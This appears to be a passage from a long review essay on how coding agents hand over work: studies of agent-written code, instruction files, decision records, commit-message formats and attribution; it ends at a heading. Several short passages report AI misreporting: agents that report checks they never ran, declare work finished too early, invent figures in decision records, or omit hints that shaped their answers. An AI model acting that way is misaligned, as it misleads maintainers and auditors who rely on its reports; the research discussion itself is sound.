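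In an ordinary team, the next person to work on the code can ask the original developer about it, which Borg's participants couldn't do. A new maintainer of the payment service may find the agent's code readable, but the engineer who commissioned it will have less to tell her about it than if he had written it himself.

Borg's and Patel's results may differ for several reasons. Borg's developers took over code that a professional had directed, read and often edited, whereas Patel's agents inherited code that no person had touched. The two teams also measured different things. Borg and colleagues compared the completion times of people who succeeded, while Patel and colleagues counted how often agents succeeded. If AI-assisted code had caused a few more people to fail, the completion times wouldn't show it. Even if Borg and colleagues had counted failures, a drop of about six points, like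 the overall drop for Claude and MiniMax, would be very hard to detect with 75 people.

People and agents may also struggle with different things. An agent can read a long function quickly but may miss an unstated assumption about errors that an experienced developer might question. None of these three experiments gave code from a current agent to a new human developer. Patel and colleagues considered including human successors but decided they would have to recruit too many.

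The three teams also didn't vary the reasons or records that came with the code. Students in Balepur's study got summaries of the agent's edits and still understood less, but the researchers didn't test the agent without summaries. The experiments therefore show what happens when people or agents work mainly from code, but they can't show how much a better handover would help.

### What happens to agent code in real projects

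Studies of public repositories cover far more code than an experiment can, over months instead of hours. But researchers can't randomly assign who writes what, and they have to infer how hard the code is to understand and change from its later history.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 popular projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human ones, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. An automatic classifier that is right about 78% of the time classified more of the later commits to agents' files as new features (22% against 15%) and fewer as bug fixes (12% against 17%).

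As with abandoned files, a lack of changes doesn't show that the code works well. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may be avoiding files they find hard to understand, or the files may be unused.

AI-assisted code does worse on other measures. A study of 806 GitHub projects by He and colleagues found that adopting Cursor led to a burst of faster development. Sawada and colleagues report that, in the same study, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. More complex code is plausibly harder to maintain, but in Patel's experiment complexity did not predict where agents would fail.

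Researchers have also studied how long a line of code survives before someone changes or deletes it, with conflicting results. Popescu and colleagues found that human lines survived longer than those of every agent they studied, while Xia and Miller found that human and agent code changed at about the same rate, but that agent code had more bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026) showed how much such results depend on the method of measurement.

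They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. For example, they varied whether each line or each pull request counted once, whether reformatting counted as a change, and whether they compared code across all projects or only within the same project. They also separated agents that a developer supervises, such as Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, from Devin, to which developers delegate whole tasks.

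Code from the supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, about as long in 19, and changed sooner in only one. Most of this advantage came from Copilot. The result for Devin depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as separate evidence, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. But lines in the same project often change together, so a thousand of them may amount to only a few independent observations. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number fell from 15 to 3, which is no more than chance would produce.

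In 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code in the same projects, the researchers found no difference in the rate of change. But only 31 projects had both, so the researchers could have detected only a difference that was roughly threefold or larger. A single pull request also contained 41.7% of all of Devin's lines, and hardly anyone changed them. Without that pull request, Devin's code looks much shorter-lived.

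The results also depend on what counts as a change. In one project, a developer restyled 128 of Devin's lines to pass an automatic style check. A simple count gives 128 changes to Devin's code, but only 17 of them altered its structure. Similarly, the measured share of changes that fix bugs depends on how the commit messages are classified. With keyword rules, Devin's code seemed to change for different reasons than human code. Classification by language models, which matched human judgments much better, showed no such difference. After correction for classification errors, bug fixes made up about a quarter of changes in both agent and human code.

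Projects differ so much that an average may be a poor guide to any one of them. In the Weave project, people or agents had changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In Mini QR, the figures were 73% and 1%. Agents also differ. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed changes from five agents and from people for 90 days after merging, in a sample of 37,623 pull requests. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people.

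The studies agree better on who maintains the code. People made 83% of the later commits to agents' files in Sawada's sample and 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' lines in Rahman's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent made about 70% of the follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests, but they counted only confirmed fixes within 30 days, a small part of all later work. Rahman and colleagues also found that when agents change agent-written code, they nearly always change their own. Devin typically did so within three days, often to continue the original task, whereas Copilot typically did so after about six weeks.

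The human share is probably somewhat too high, since people can commit an agent's work under their own names. It fell from 87.7% to 83.7% when Rahman and colleagues also counted commits that name an agent as co-author, but this still misses agent work committed without a co-author line. Their data end in December 2025 and Sawada's in January 2026, before the steep rise in agent-written pull requests, so agents may do more of the maintenance today.

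## What documentation do coding agents write now, and is it useful?

Coding agents write much of their documentation for other agents, although people still make most of the later changes to the agents' code. Developers have agents keep instructions, plans and progress notes in files that the agent in the next session can read. Human maintainers can open most of these files too, and in some projects the files may be the only explanation of the software.

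### Instruction files and memory

Several coding agents load an instruction file called AGENTS.md at the start of every session, and Claude Code loads one called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic recommends using CLAUDE.md to record build and test commands, coding standards, architectural decisions and naming conventions, and sharing it with the team through version control. People write many of these instruction files, but Claude Code can also generate a first version from the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examined 3,602 instruction files and found that about a quarter were first added in commits with visible traces of an agent.

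Most instructions for coding agents don't include a reason. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories, 26.3% of which had instructions for agents. About 74% of the individual instructions gave no reason. They also cite a survey in which developers said they change instructions mainly to correct an agent's mistakes, usually by adding something else the agent must not do. If the new instruction doesn't include a reason, a maintainer can't tell from it what the mistake was.

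Claude Code also keeps its own notes, called auto memory, based on the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into every session. Engineer's Codex's *DevTools Summary* points out that these notes stay on one developer's machine, so a colleague who takes over the code won't see them. Anthropic has introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming" for agents on its own platform, which reviews past sessions and revises the stored memories. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a person can review the revisions first or let them be applied automatically.

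What an agent writes for people depends partly on its default instructions. Claude Code's earlier instructions included "default to writing no comments" and ruled out planning and decision documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments. Newer models are instead told to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. In a codebase with few comments, an agent that follows this instruction will probably add few, even after making a choice that needs explaining.

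### Carrying a long task across sessions

Some tasks are too long for one session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reports that when Claude had to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions, it tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. The next session then had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, a new session would see how much already worked and declare the job done too early.

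Anthropic's solution begins with a setup session. The agent expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 for the website, each with steps for testing it and marked as not yet working. It also creates a start-up script, a file for progress notes and a first Git commit.

walkinglabs' *CLAUDE.md*, a template that uses similar files, sets out what each later session should do. The agent reads the progress notes, the feature list and the last five commits. It runs the start-up script and checks whether anything basic is already broken. It then picks one unfinished feature and works on it until it has either verified it or written down why it is stuck. At the end, Anthropic wants the agent to update the notes and leave code that a developer could build on without cleaning up first.

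In a follow-up from 2026, Anthropic divided the work among a planning agent, a building agent and an evaluating agent, which communicated through files. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. When the agents built a program for making video games, the agreement for one stage listed 27 criteria. A maintainer could read such an agreement to learn how the software was supposed to behave.

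But as its models improved, Anthropic simplified this arrangement. Claude Opus 4.5 could work through a whole project in one continuous session, with automatic summaries, so Anthropic no longer started fresh agents from handover files. With Opus 4.6, it also dropped the separate stages. A team that keeps handover files only for its agent may stop once the agent no longer needs them, but the people who maintain the software will need an explanation just as much as before.

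OpenAI has tried a more permanent set of documents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines for which Codex wrote all the code and documentation in five months. The team first put everything into one large AGENTS.md, but the file took up space the agent needed for the task and filled with outdated rules that were hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. Automatic checks verify that these documents are up to date and linked to one another, and an agent regularly looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections.

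For complex work, Codex keeps an execution plan in the repository. OpenAI's rules for these plans, in a copy hosted by Morph, require a dated progress list, a section on surprises, a log of decisions with the reason, date and author of each, and a review of what remains undone. A forum user's partial reconstruction of the template, *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, requires that an agent with no memory, or a human novice, be able to follow the plan from start to finish.

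Lopopolo's team nevertheless designed the repository primarily for Codex to understand, and accepts code that doesn't match human stylistic preferences. Lopopolo doesn't report whether a newcomer could take over the product from its documents, and says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design will remain over years.

### What agents read and write

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, measured how agents use documentation. They sampled 557 sessions from the SWE-chat collection of published logs and extracted 94,813 events, such as opening a file or running a test. Of these, 3,033 involved documentation. They sorted the documents using rules based on file name and location, and used a language model for the unclear cases.

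| Type of document | Share of interactions | Times read or searched | Times created or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instruction files | 35.4% | 545 | 526 |
| Agents' working notes | 25.1% | 382 | 367 |
| Tasks and requirements | 9.9% | 129 | 170 |
| Configuration | 6.8% | 195 | 10 |
| README files | 6.5% | 89 | 107 |
| Architecture and decision records | 4.0% | 69 | 51 |
| API references | 1.3% | 37 | 3 |

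Instruction files and working notes, such as plans and review logs, together made up 60.5% of the interactions. Nine types of classical technical documentation made up 10.6%. These include architecture documents, installation guides and API references, which describe the functions a program offers to other programs. The 10.6% share rises to 33.8% if classical documentation also includes README files (a project's introduction for people), requirements and configuration documents.

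The sample contained extra sessions from less common agents. Correcting for this lowers the share of agent-facing documents from 60.5% to about 55%, or to about half if we count only reads. But Gao and Chen couldn't count the instruction files that agents load automatically at the start of a session, so agents load these files more often than these figures show. Nobody checked by hand how the documents were sorted, so the categories are uncertain, especially the smaller ones.

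Agents rarely turned to documentation when something went wrong. Across 2,034 failures, their first response was to read code in 31% of cases and documentation in 5.4%. They also ran fewer tests than usual just after reading a document, and Gao and Chen saw no case of an agent explicitly checking code against its documentation. Agents may have compared the two in their reasoning, which the researchers couldn't see. But if agents seldom check, they can read an incorrect document many times without noticing the error.

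Gao and Chen also analysed 33,097 agent-written pull requests from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, to find out whether code or documentation comes first. About 41.5% changed documentation. In 4,386 of them, agents changed both code and documentation over several commits. Code came first in 47.3% of these and documentation in 10.0%, while in 42.6% the agent first changed both in the same commit. Writing documentation after the code works for describing what the code does, but it is riskier for recording the reasons behind the code, because a summary may have left them out by then.

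### Do instruction files match the code?

Ghimire and Damian checked two kinds of statement that a program can compare with the code: the locations of files and folders, and dependency rules, which forbid one part of the software from using another part or an outside library.

The researchers extracted 41,090 of these locations and estimated, after reviewing a sample by hand, that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% for README files in the same projects. Over a typical follow-up of 1.7 months, 2.6% of the correct locations became outdated. Developers or agents corrected or removed 61% of these, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had typically been wrong for about two months when the study ended.

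Dependency rules were less reliable. Of the 184 rules the researchers could test, 33 (18%) were already untrue when they were written. The real share is probably higher, because the program had missed violations of 5 of the 40 rules they rechecked. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, so the team had apparently written down the design it wanted rather than describing the existing code.

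One project, for example, had a rule against using a certain library in business code, but its code used that library 107 times. A new colleague would ask about the contradiction, but an agent has only the rule and the code to go on, and a maintainer with nobody to ask is in much the same position. Another project explained that it was removing a library it had forbidden, so agents and maintainers know how to treat both old and new code.

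Ghimire and Damian also cite a study by Treude and Baltes that found outdated names of code elements in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories. This is much higher than 2.2%, but a repository counts if its files contain even one outdated name. Neither study checked whether the reasons behind the instructions still held, which is much harder to automate.

It isn't clear how well developers maintain these files over longer periods. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, 38% of the files had never changed after their creation, although the typical project had only 67 days of history. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of over 2,300 files, which found that developers actively maintained them through small edits. Both findings may be right, since some teams could revise their file every week while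 others forget about it.

Voria and colleagues have published a detailed plan for a larger study but no results yet. They intend to classify the changes in more than 10,000 commits as corrections or enhancements of various kinds. They will then compare how complex the code was that agents wrote after each kind of change, and how often it needed fixing. The results could show which changes tend to precede better code, but not whether the changes caused the improvement.

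### When does a description help an agent?

Even an accurate description may not help an agent that can read the code. For *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) built three small programs, each with a contract, or intended behaviour, that the code did not enforce. One program decided whether to grant someone access. Its code checked rules in the order it received them and applied the first match. Under the contract, it should have gone by priority, with a rule denying access overriding a rule of equal priority that allowed it.

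A weak model had to add a function that followed the contract. It failed all three attempts on each program without a description of the contract, and succeeded every time with one. When a description only restated what the model could read in the code, the model succeeded with or without it, including on one real file of 423 lines.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because only the description contained the contract. In a more informative variation on the access-control task, Arman and Molybog replaced their description with one from OpenWiki, a tool that generates documentation for coding agents. The OpenWiki description correctly stated that the program applied rules in the order it received them, but the model failed all four attempts. A tool that works only from the code can describe the existing behaviour accurately and still miss what the author intended.

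Arman and Molybog then tested descriptions on real software problems. On 58 tasks where the agent could read the source code, it solved 33 without a description and 29 with a short one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a smaller test with a stronger model, the agent solved 9 of 15 tasks without a description, 8 with a short one and 4 with a full-length one. The researchers think the full-length descriptions encouraged it to rewrite files that needed only a small fix. But when the researchers hid the source file, descriptions raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%.

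A model generated these descriptions from the code, so they could contain little about intent that the code didn't already show. The larger tests therefore didn't assess notes that record an engineer's remark or the reason for rejecting an alternative. The small experiment suggests that such notes could help, but it used invented programs and descriptions written by people.

Ghimire and Damian cite one study in which AGENTS.md instruction files made agents faster, and others that found higher costs and little or no gain in success. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed explicit instructions well but did not benefit from overviews of the repository. According to Zhang and colleagues, the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as a rule against reorganising unrelated code.

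### Can a human maintainer use the same notes?

Arman and Molybog tested only agents. Their finding about hidden contracts should apply to people too, as with the payment service's 48-hour setting. Their finding about redundant descriptions probably doesn't, because an agent can read a 423-line file in seconds, whereas a maintainer may need most of an hour to understand it. Reading a paragraph about which file to open saves her time, even if she could have found everything in it in the code.

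A summary can also help agents when there is a lot of code. In another of Arman and Molybog's experiments, the agent could see only the parts of a file that it asked for. A description made no difference for most files. For one large file, the agent passed all but one test in every attempt without a description, and passed them all in every attempt with one. It takes much less code before a person can't read everything, so OpenAI's guide to modernising old software has Codex write a plain-language overview for engineers who haven't read all the code.

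Advice on writing for agents can therefore conflict with what people need. Anthropic now suggests keeping CLAUDE.md short, focusing on pitfalls in the codebase and leaving out what Claude can see from the files. That would remove much of the overview a newcomer wants, which may not exist anywhere else. In the projects Ghimire and Damian studied, the README files named only 1,857 locations, compared with 41,090 in the instruction files. A team that shortens its instruction file should move the overview to the README or a separate architecture document.

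Notes for the next agent help a human maintainer most when they record something that neither could learn from the code. Many mainly record progress, which is of little use once the work is finished. If the agent that repaired the payment service had used Anthropic's feature list, the maintainer might find an entry for "a repeated payment produces one charge", marked as working. The instruction file might contain a rule against keeping keys for less than 48 hours, probably without the reason for it. Claude's memory might contain the reason, but it would be stored on the laptop of the engineer who started the session.

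An execution plan with a decision log would serve her better because it would give the reason for the 48 hours, with a date, and would still be in the repository a year later. She would have to know it existed, though, because she would be looking at the setting and the plan would be in a folder of completed work. The agent could solve that with a one-line comment beside the setting that gives the reason and names the plan.

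## How can the reasons for design choices be kept?

A comment beside the 48-hour setting has room for one reason, but the choice between a database lock and a request key needs a longer explanation, as do most choices that shape a whole system. Researchers have looked for good ways to record such reasons since the 1970s, but software teams seldom kept the records up to date. Agents remove one of the main obstacles, the effort of writing, but they also introduce a new problem, since the reason an agent writes down may not be the actual reason for its choice.

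### Why the early systems failed

One early notation was IBIS (Issue-Based Information System), which the planning theorist Horst Rittel developed for problems that people can't agree how to describe. Its users write down an issue, the possible positions on it, and the arguments for and against each. A later notation, QOC, uses questions, options and criteria. For the payment service, the question would be how to prevent a second charge, and the options the lock and the request key. One criterion would be that the service keeps working when many people pay at once. In a QOC diagram, a solid line would connect this criterion to the key, which meets it, and a dotted line would connect it to the lock, which doesn't.

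Horner and Atwood, in *Design Rationale* (2006), asked why far more papers described systems for recording design reasons than reported successes with them. One answer was that designers do the extra work while other people get the benefit. During routine work, designers see nothing worth writing down, and when something unexpected happens, they need all their attention for the problem. Some deliberately leave out reasons that others could later use against them.

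Even a diligent designer can't know what a later reader will ask. Horner and Atwood cite Karsenty's study of design evaluation meetings, where questions about the reasons for the design were by far the most common kind. The rationale documents contained answers to only 41% of them.

*Collaborative design in system development* (Candy and Edmonds, 1993) describes a software team that tried to record its reasons while redesigning a system. Having to justify its options and decisions as it went along disrupted the team's design work. Candy and Edmonds concluded that the resulting rationale was a rationalisation after the event, not a true account of how the design came about. They still thought such a document might help people who worked on the software later.

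This was one team, and better evidence is scarce. *Design rationale* (2008) notes that many, if not most, research projects in the field had little or no empirical evaluation. So although teams fairly clearly didn't want to keep these records, it's much less clear whether the records would have been worth the effort.

### The decision record

Michael Nygard proposed something much smaller in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He was concerned that newcomers who don't know the reasons for a puzzling decision can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. A team that accepts too many decisions this way becomes afraid to change anything, while a blind change can damage something no test covers. The maintainer who cut the 48-hour setting to one hour made a blind change.

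Nygard's decision record is a text file of one or two pages that covers a single decision and sits in the repository with the code. It has five parts:

- Title: a number and a short noun phrase.
- Context: the facts and pressures behind the decision, in neutral language.
- Decision: what the team will do, in full sentences that begin "We will".
- Status: proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded.
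- Consequences: everything that follows from the decision, including the drawbacks.

When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and refers the reader to the new one. Cognitect had used the format for only a few months when Nygard described it. Six to ten developers had rotated through the projects by then, and all said they appreciated the context the records gave them. *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide on Martin Fowler's website, credits Nygard with coining the term and arguing for a lightweight document, but not with the idea of logging decisions.

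The original format has no separate place for rejected options. Some later templates add one, and the payment service needs it because of the lock. The agent could have left this record:

> ADR 12: Unique request keys for payments
>
> Status: Proposed by the coding agent on 9 June 2025. No engineer has accepted it yet.
>
> Context: The connection sometimes drops after the payment service has charged a card but before the app receives the confirmation. The app then sends the payment again, and the service charges the card twice. According to the engineer, the mobile app resends failed payments for up to 24 hours. The agent has not checked this in the app's code.
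>
> Considered option: The service could lock each order in the database. In a trial with many simultaneous payments, the service stalled because each lock tied up a database connection until the card company replied, which can take thirty seconds.
>
> Decision: We will give each purchase a random key, which the app sends with every retry. The service will store the key before it charges the card. If the same key arrives again, the service will return the earlier result. We will keep keys for 48 hours.
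>
> Consequences: A repeated payment produces one charge as long as the app sends the original key and the service still has it. If we keep keys for less time than the app keeps resending, the service can charge a customer twice. The table of keys will grow with the number of purchases. We have tested this only against a simulated card company.

The maintainer could see from this record that the 24 hours came from a remark and that nobody had confirmed it.

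### Reasons in the commit message

Few teams would want a page like this for every small choice. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, argues that decision records miss most of the choices in ordinary code, such as how one function handles errors, and that separate files go out of date. The Lore format instead puts the reasons in the commit message. It uses Git's "trailers", which are lines at the end of a message with a name and a value, such as the line that names an agent as co-author.

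The first line of a Lore message explains why the author made the change. A short description follows, and then any of nine trailers, all of them optional:

| Trailer | Content |
|---|---|
| Constraint | A rule that shaped the decision and may still apply |
| Rejected | An alternative and the reason for dismissing it |
| Confidence | The author's own rating: low, medium or high |
| Scope-risk | How much the change could affect: narrow, moderate or wide |
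| Reversibility | Clean, migration-needed or irreversible |
| Directive | An instruction for whoever changes the code next |
| Tested | What the author verified, and how |
| Not-tested | What the author did not verify, and why |
| Related | The IDs of related commits |

For the payment service, the message might be:

```
Stop double charges when the app resends a payment

The app resends a payment if the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Each purchase now has a random key, and the service charges only once per key. ADR 12 records this decision.

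Constraint: App resends for up to 24 hours (engineer's remark)
Rejected: Database lock per order | stalled under load
Confidence: medium
Scope-risk: moderate
Reversibility: migration-needed
Directive: Keep keys longer than the app keeps resending
Tested: Repeat after one second, simulated card company
Not-tested: Later repeats; the real card company
```

The maintainer could find this message without knowing that it existed. Running Git's blame command on the 48-hour line would lead her to the commit that contains it. If someone had since reformatted the line, blame would point to the later commit and she would have to search further back. An agent could use Lore's command-line tool to load all the earlier decisions about a file before editing it. Another of the tool's commands lists constraints that may be out of date.

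A Lore message can become outdated when something outside the code changes, although Stetsenko claims it can't get out of sync with the code itself, because Git stores the message and the change together. If the app's developers extend the resending period to 72 hours, the message will still give 24, and the team can't correct it without rewriting the project's history. Someone would have to record the new constraint in a later commit.

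Stetsenko also answers several objections. One is that these messages take too much work. Stetsenko replies that an agent already has the reasons in its context, so a person only has to review the messages, but concedes that people may approve poor ones. Another objection is that future models will be able to read whole projects at once. Stetsenko replies that they still won't find a rejected alternative that nobody wrote down. Entries may also be false. Stetsenko argues that a fixed structure makes them easier to audit, but concedes that it doesn't make them trustworthy. Stetsenko also concedes that decision records remain better for choices that affect many parts of a system.

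Stetsenko reports no test of whether Lore helps, but proposes one in which two teams would work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with conventional messages. The measures would include how often agents succeed, how many rounds of review a change needs, and how often someone proposes an approach the team has already rejected. The last measure is a good one because the "Rejected" trailer exists to prevent such proposals. But with only one team on each side, it would be hard to tell the effect of Lore from the difference between the teams.

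### Choices that nobody mentioned

An agent can explain a choice in a commit message only if it treats it as a choice, and models often fill gaps in a request without doing so. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls this an implicit assumption and defines it by three conditions: the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but change the program's behavior. In Wu's example, someone asks for a login system and gets one that protects passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Ordinary tests still pass because the login works.

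AssumptionMiner is a tool that lists these assumptions. Wu describes it as producing them together with the code, but in the procedure itself, a model examines the finished code and the original request. It looks for every design decision that the request didn't require and names a realistic alternative to each. The tool stores each assumption as a record with these fields:

- an ID
- one of six categories: input validation, data format, error policy, persistence, performance or security
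- a description
- a rationale, meaning why the model made this choice
- the alternatives
- the lines of code that depend on the assumption
- a confidence score from 0 to 1
- a severity of low, medium or high

Wu tested the tool on 180 programming tasks with 676 known assumptions, about four per task, although the programs averaged only 11 lines. Results were scored with F1, which combines the share of known assumptions a tool finds with the share of its findings that are correct, up to a maximum of 1. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 when an assumption only had to be in the right category, and 0.66 when its description also had to refer to the same decision. A simple program that looked only at code comments scored 0.23 and 0.08, respectively.

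These scores depend on a list of assumptions that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote. Wu and a second developer checked the list for 30 of the tasks and agreed that 110 of its 111 entries were valid. For the other 150 tasks, the scores measure only the models' agreement with GPT-4o. Some of the errors would badly mislead a maintainer. In one, a model reported that login tokens expired after an hour, when the code had no expiry.

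A developer can also revise an assumption and have the tool rewrite only the code that depends on it. This changed less code than the other methods Wu tried, but only 83% of the resulting programs compiled, compared with 100% for the other methods. The failures usually occurred because the revision broke code linked to another assumption. Replacing MD5, for example, could break the code that handled a wrong password.

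For the payment service, a tool like this might well flag the 48 hours as an assumption and suggest 24 or 72 as alternatives. It couldn't supply the engineer's remark about the mobile app, because the remark isn't in the original request or the code.

### Asking before the code exists

The engineer already knew about the 24 hours, so a tool could have asked about them. Models don't reliably ask on their own. Wu cites HumanEvalComm, a benchmark of unclear and incomplete programming tasks, on which models usually wrote code instead of asking. ClarifyGPT addresses this by detecting ambiguous requests and asking about them, and TiCoder by writing tests that the user can confirm or reject. Wu argues that such questions concern what might matter and may miss the decisions the model later makes.

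*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) presents a more demanding tool called Sdlicit. It turns a client's brief into a formal statement of work, then guides the engineer through decision records field by field. A questioning agent challenges the engineer's assumptions, and the engineer has to state an intention and defend it before anyone writes code. Sdlicit then generates requirements and test scenarios that refer to these decisions. If the shop's engineer had used it and been asked how long the app keeps trying, they could have documented the 24 hours on the first day.

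But nobody knows yet how well the questioning works. Krijgsman and colleagues switched off the agent that asks the questions in all their experiments because it needs a person to answer. The rest of the system produced more than five times as many cross-references between documents as a single prompt did. These links make the documents easier to navigate but don't improve the reasons recorded in them.

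Another of their experiments bears on whether an agent could reconstruct lost reasons later. They gave Sdlicit only the original problem descriptions from ten real decision records in Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft project. A language model compared Sdlicit's answers with the real records. Four decisions matched, and the other six were different but justifiable. In eight cases, Sdlicit's alternatives diverged from those the team had listed, and in two they partly overlapped.

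An agent explaining an old decision without records could easily make the same kind of error. It would offer sensible alternatives, and a maintainer couldn't tell that the team had never considered them. The code would help the agent identify the decision, but rarely the options the team rejected.

### Is the written reason the real one?

Even a reason recorded at the time may not be the real one. ADR 12 explains why the shop must keep keys for more than 24 hours, but not why the agent chose 48 rather than 30 or 72. If the engineer asked, the agent would probably answer that an extra day leaves a safe margin. That may be how it decided, or it may have picked 48 because the number is common in the code it learned from and used the margin to justify the choice afterwards.

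Candy and Edmonds saw human designers rationalise in much the same way, and there is evidence that models do too. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow the hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is old now, and a quiz is very different from a design choice, so we can't infer from this figure how often a current agent gives the wrong reason for its code. AssumptionMiner's records have a field for the model's rationale, but Wu's scores don't cover it, and Wu leaves open why a model makes a particular assumption.

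A decision record can also contain details that nobody on the project supplied. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) tests an agent that writes decision records from meeting transcripts. The agent extracts the decisions, criticises and revises its own list, and then adds background from the web and from other projects' records. In its record of a student team's meeting about an online shooting game, the agent wrote that the network should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Neither figure was in the transcript. The researchers traced both to a record the agent had retrieved from outside the project.

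The agent also recorded some tentative ideas as accepted decisions. Still, its records covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that four senior architects had identified across five meetings, and meeting participants rated the records clear and complete in 51 of 55 assessments. But a clear record can still contain an invented number, and a precise figure may even make the record look more reliable. The researchers could identify the error because they had the transcript. A maintainer with only the finished record might spend weeks keeping the game within a limit that nobody had set.

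One reply is that a maintainer needs constraints she can check and doesn't need to know what went on inside the model. She can find out whether the app resends payments for 24 hours by reading its code or asking its developers. If she doubts that the lock stalls under load, she can repeat the trial. On this view, the most useful parts of a Lore message are the constraints, the rejected alternatives and the list of what the agent didn't test, while its confidence rating is worth very little.

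I accept most of this reply for maintainers, but a written constraint can be true and still not be the one that mattered. Suppose the agent had also chosen 48 hours because the shop's accounting system resends some payments the next day, but hadn't written that down. The maintainer could respect the written constraint, set the period to 30 hours and still cause double charges.

The reply isn't enough for an auditor. The shop's bank may want to know whether anyone had considered the resending period when the engineer approved the change. A correct constraint doesn't show this, because someone could have added it after the first complaint. The auditor also can't rely on the "Tested" line alone, since agents sometimes report checks they never ran.

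Documentation that helps a maintainer can make an audit harder. In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements argued that no team designs software in a fully rational order, but that its documents should look as if it had. They wanted the team to rewrite the design documents after each change as though the change had been part of the original design, and they openly called this faking. They also wanted the documents to record rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them, so a maintainer would get a clean explanation that still covered the lock. But an auditor couldn't tell from the rewritten documents what the team believed at the time, or when it changed its mind. Nygard's rule of keeping superseded records avoids this problem, provided nobody quietly edits the old ones.

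### What architects want to decide themselves

Practising architects seem happy to let agents write these records. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion with 22 people at a software conference in Germany in July 2026. Drafting decision records was among the most common and least controversial uses of AI that participants mentioned. One participant said the records also serve as a memory for agents between sessions.

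The group strongly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, be accountable for them, and write the rules that developers and agents must follow. An agent could suggest options and compare them, but a person should choose. One participant described a document of such rules that only humans may edit, because it has to be short and precise and governs everyone's work. For everything else, the group thought that how closely people check should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change. Some participants were willing to accept things they didn't fully understand if a mistake could do only limited damage.

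These views come from people who care enough about architecture to attend a conference on it. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 worked in universities, and six rated themselves novices with AI tools. In the discussion, participants said which decisions they wanted to keep making themselves, and these may differ from the ones they actually make when they are busy.

Van Heesch and colleagues themselves warn that when an agent asks for confirmation too often, people start to approve without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. They call this "fly-by approval". An engineer could change the status of ADR 12 from proposed to accepted in a second, without asking the app's developers about the 24 hours. The record would then name someone who had approved the decision without really making it.

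## How can a project record which parts an AI wrote?

The person Git's history lists for a line of code may not have written it. Maintainers who want to know which model or session produced a change have to record this separately. The record can be a simple label in the commit message or, for more detail, an entry for each group of lines.

### What Git leaves out

Each Git commit contains an author's name and email address, but no field for a model or a session. An agent that runs on a developer's computer often commits under the developer's name. That is why the shop's maintainer ran the blame command on the 48-hour setting and saw the name of an engineer who hadn't written it. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out that blame can't show whether a person, an AI or both changed a line.

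How much an agent discloses depends on the product. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) explains how a large dataset of GitHub pull requests identifies the work of five agents. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, and Cursor usually leaves its name in the commit. Claude Code uses the developer's account, so the dataset's only evidence of its work is the lines it adds to the commit message. If a user turns those lines off, the work looks human. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the dataset's supposedly human pull requests disclosed an agent's help in their own text, and an unknown number of others may have had help without disclosing it.

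SWE-chat contains session logs from 205 projects, but *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that 117 of them have no AI-authored commits. Some sessions may not have led to a commit, but in other cases the developer probably committed the agent's work without labeling it.

In *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), developers said they had trouble telling AI-generated code from their own, especially when the two were mixed before a commit. One wanted a tool that would show which sections the AI had generated and from which prompts. Such a tool has to record the origin of code during the session, because the developer may not be able to reconstruct it afterwards.

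### Agent Trace

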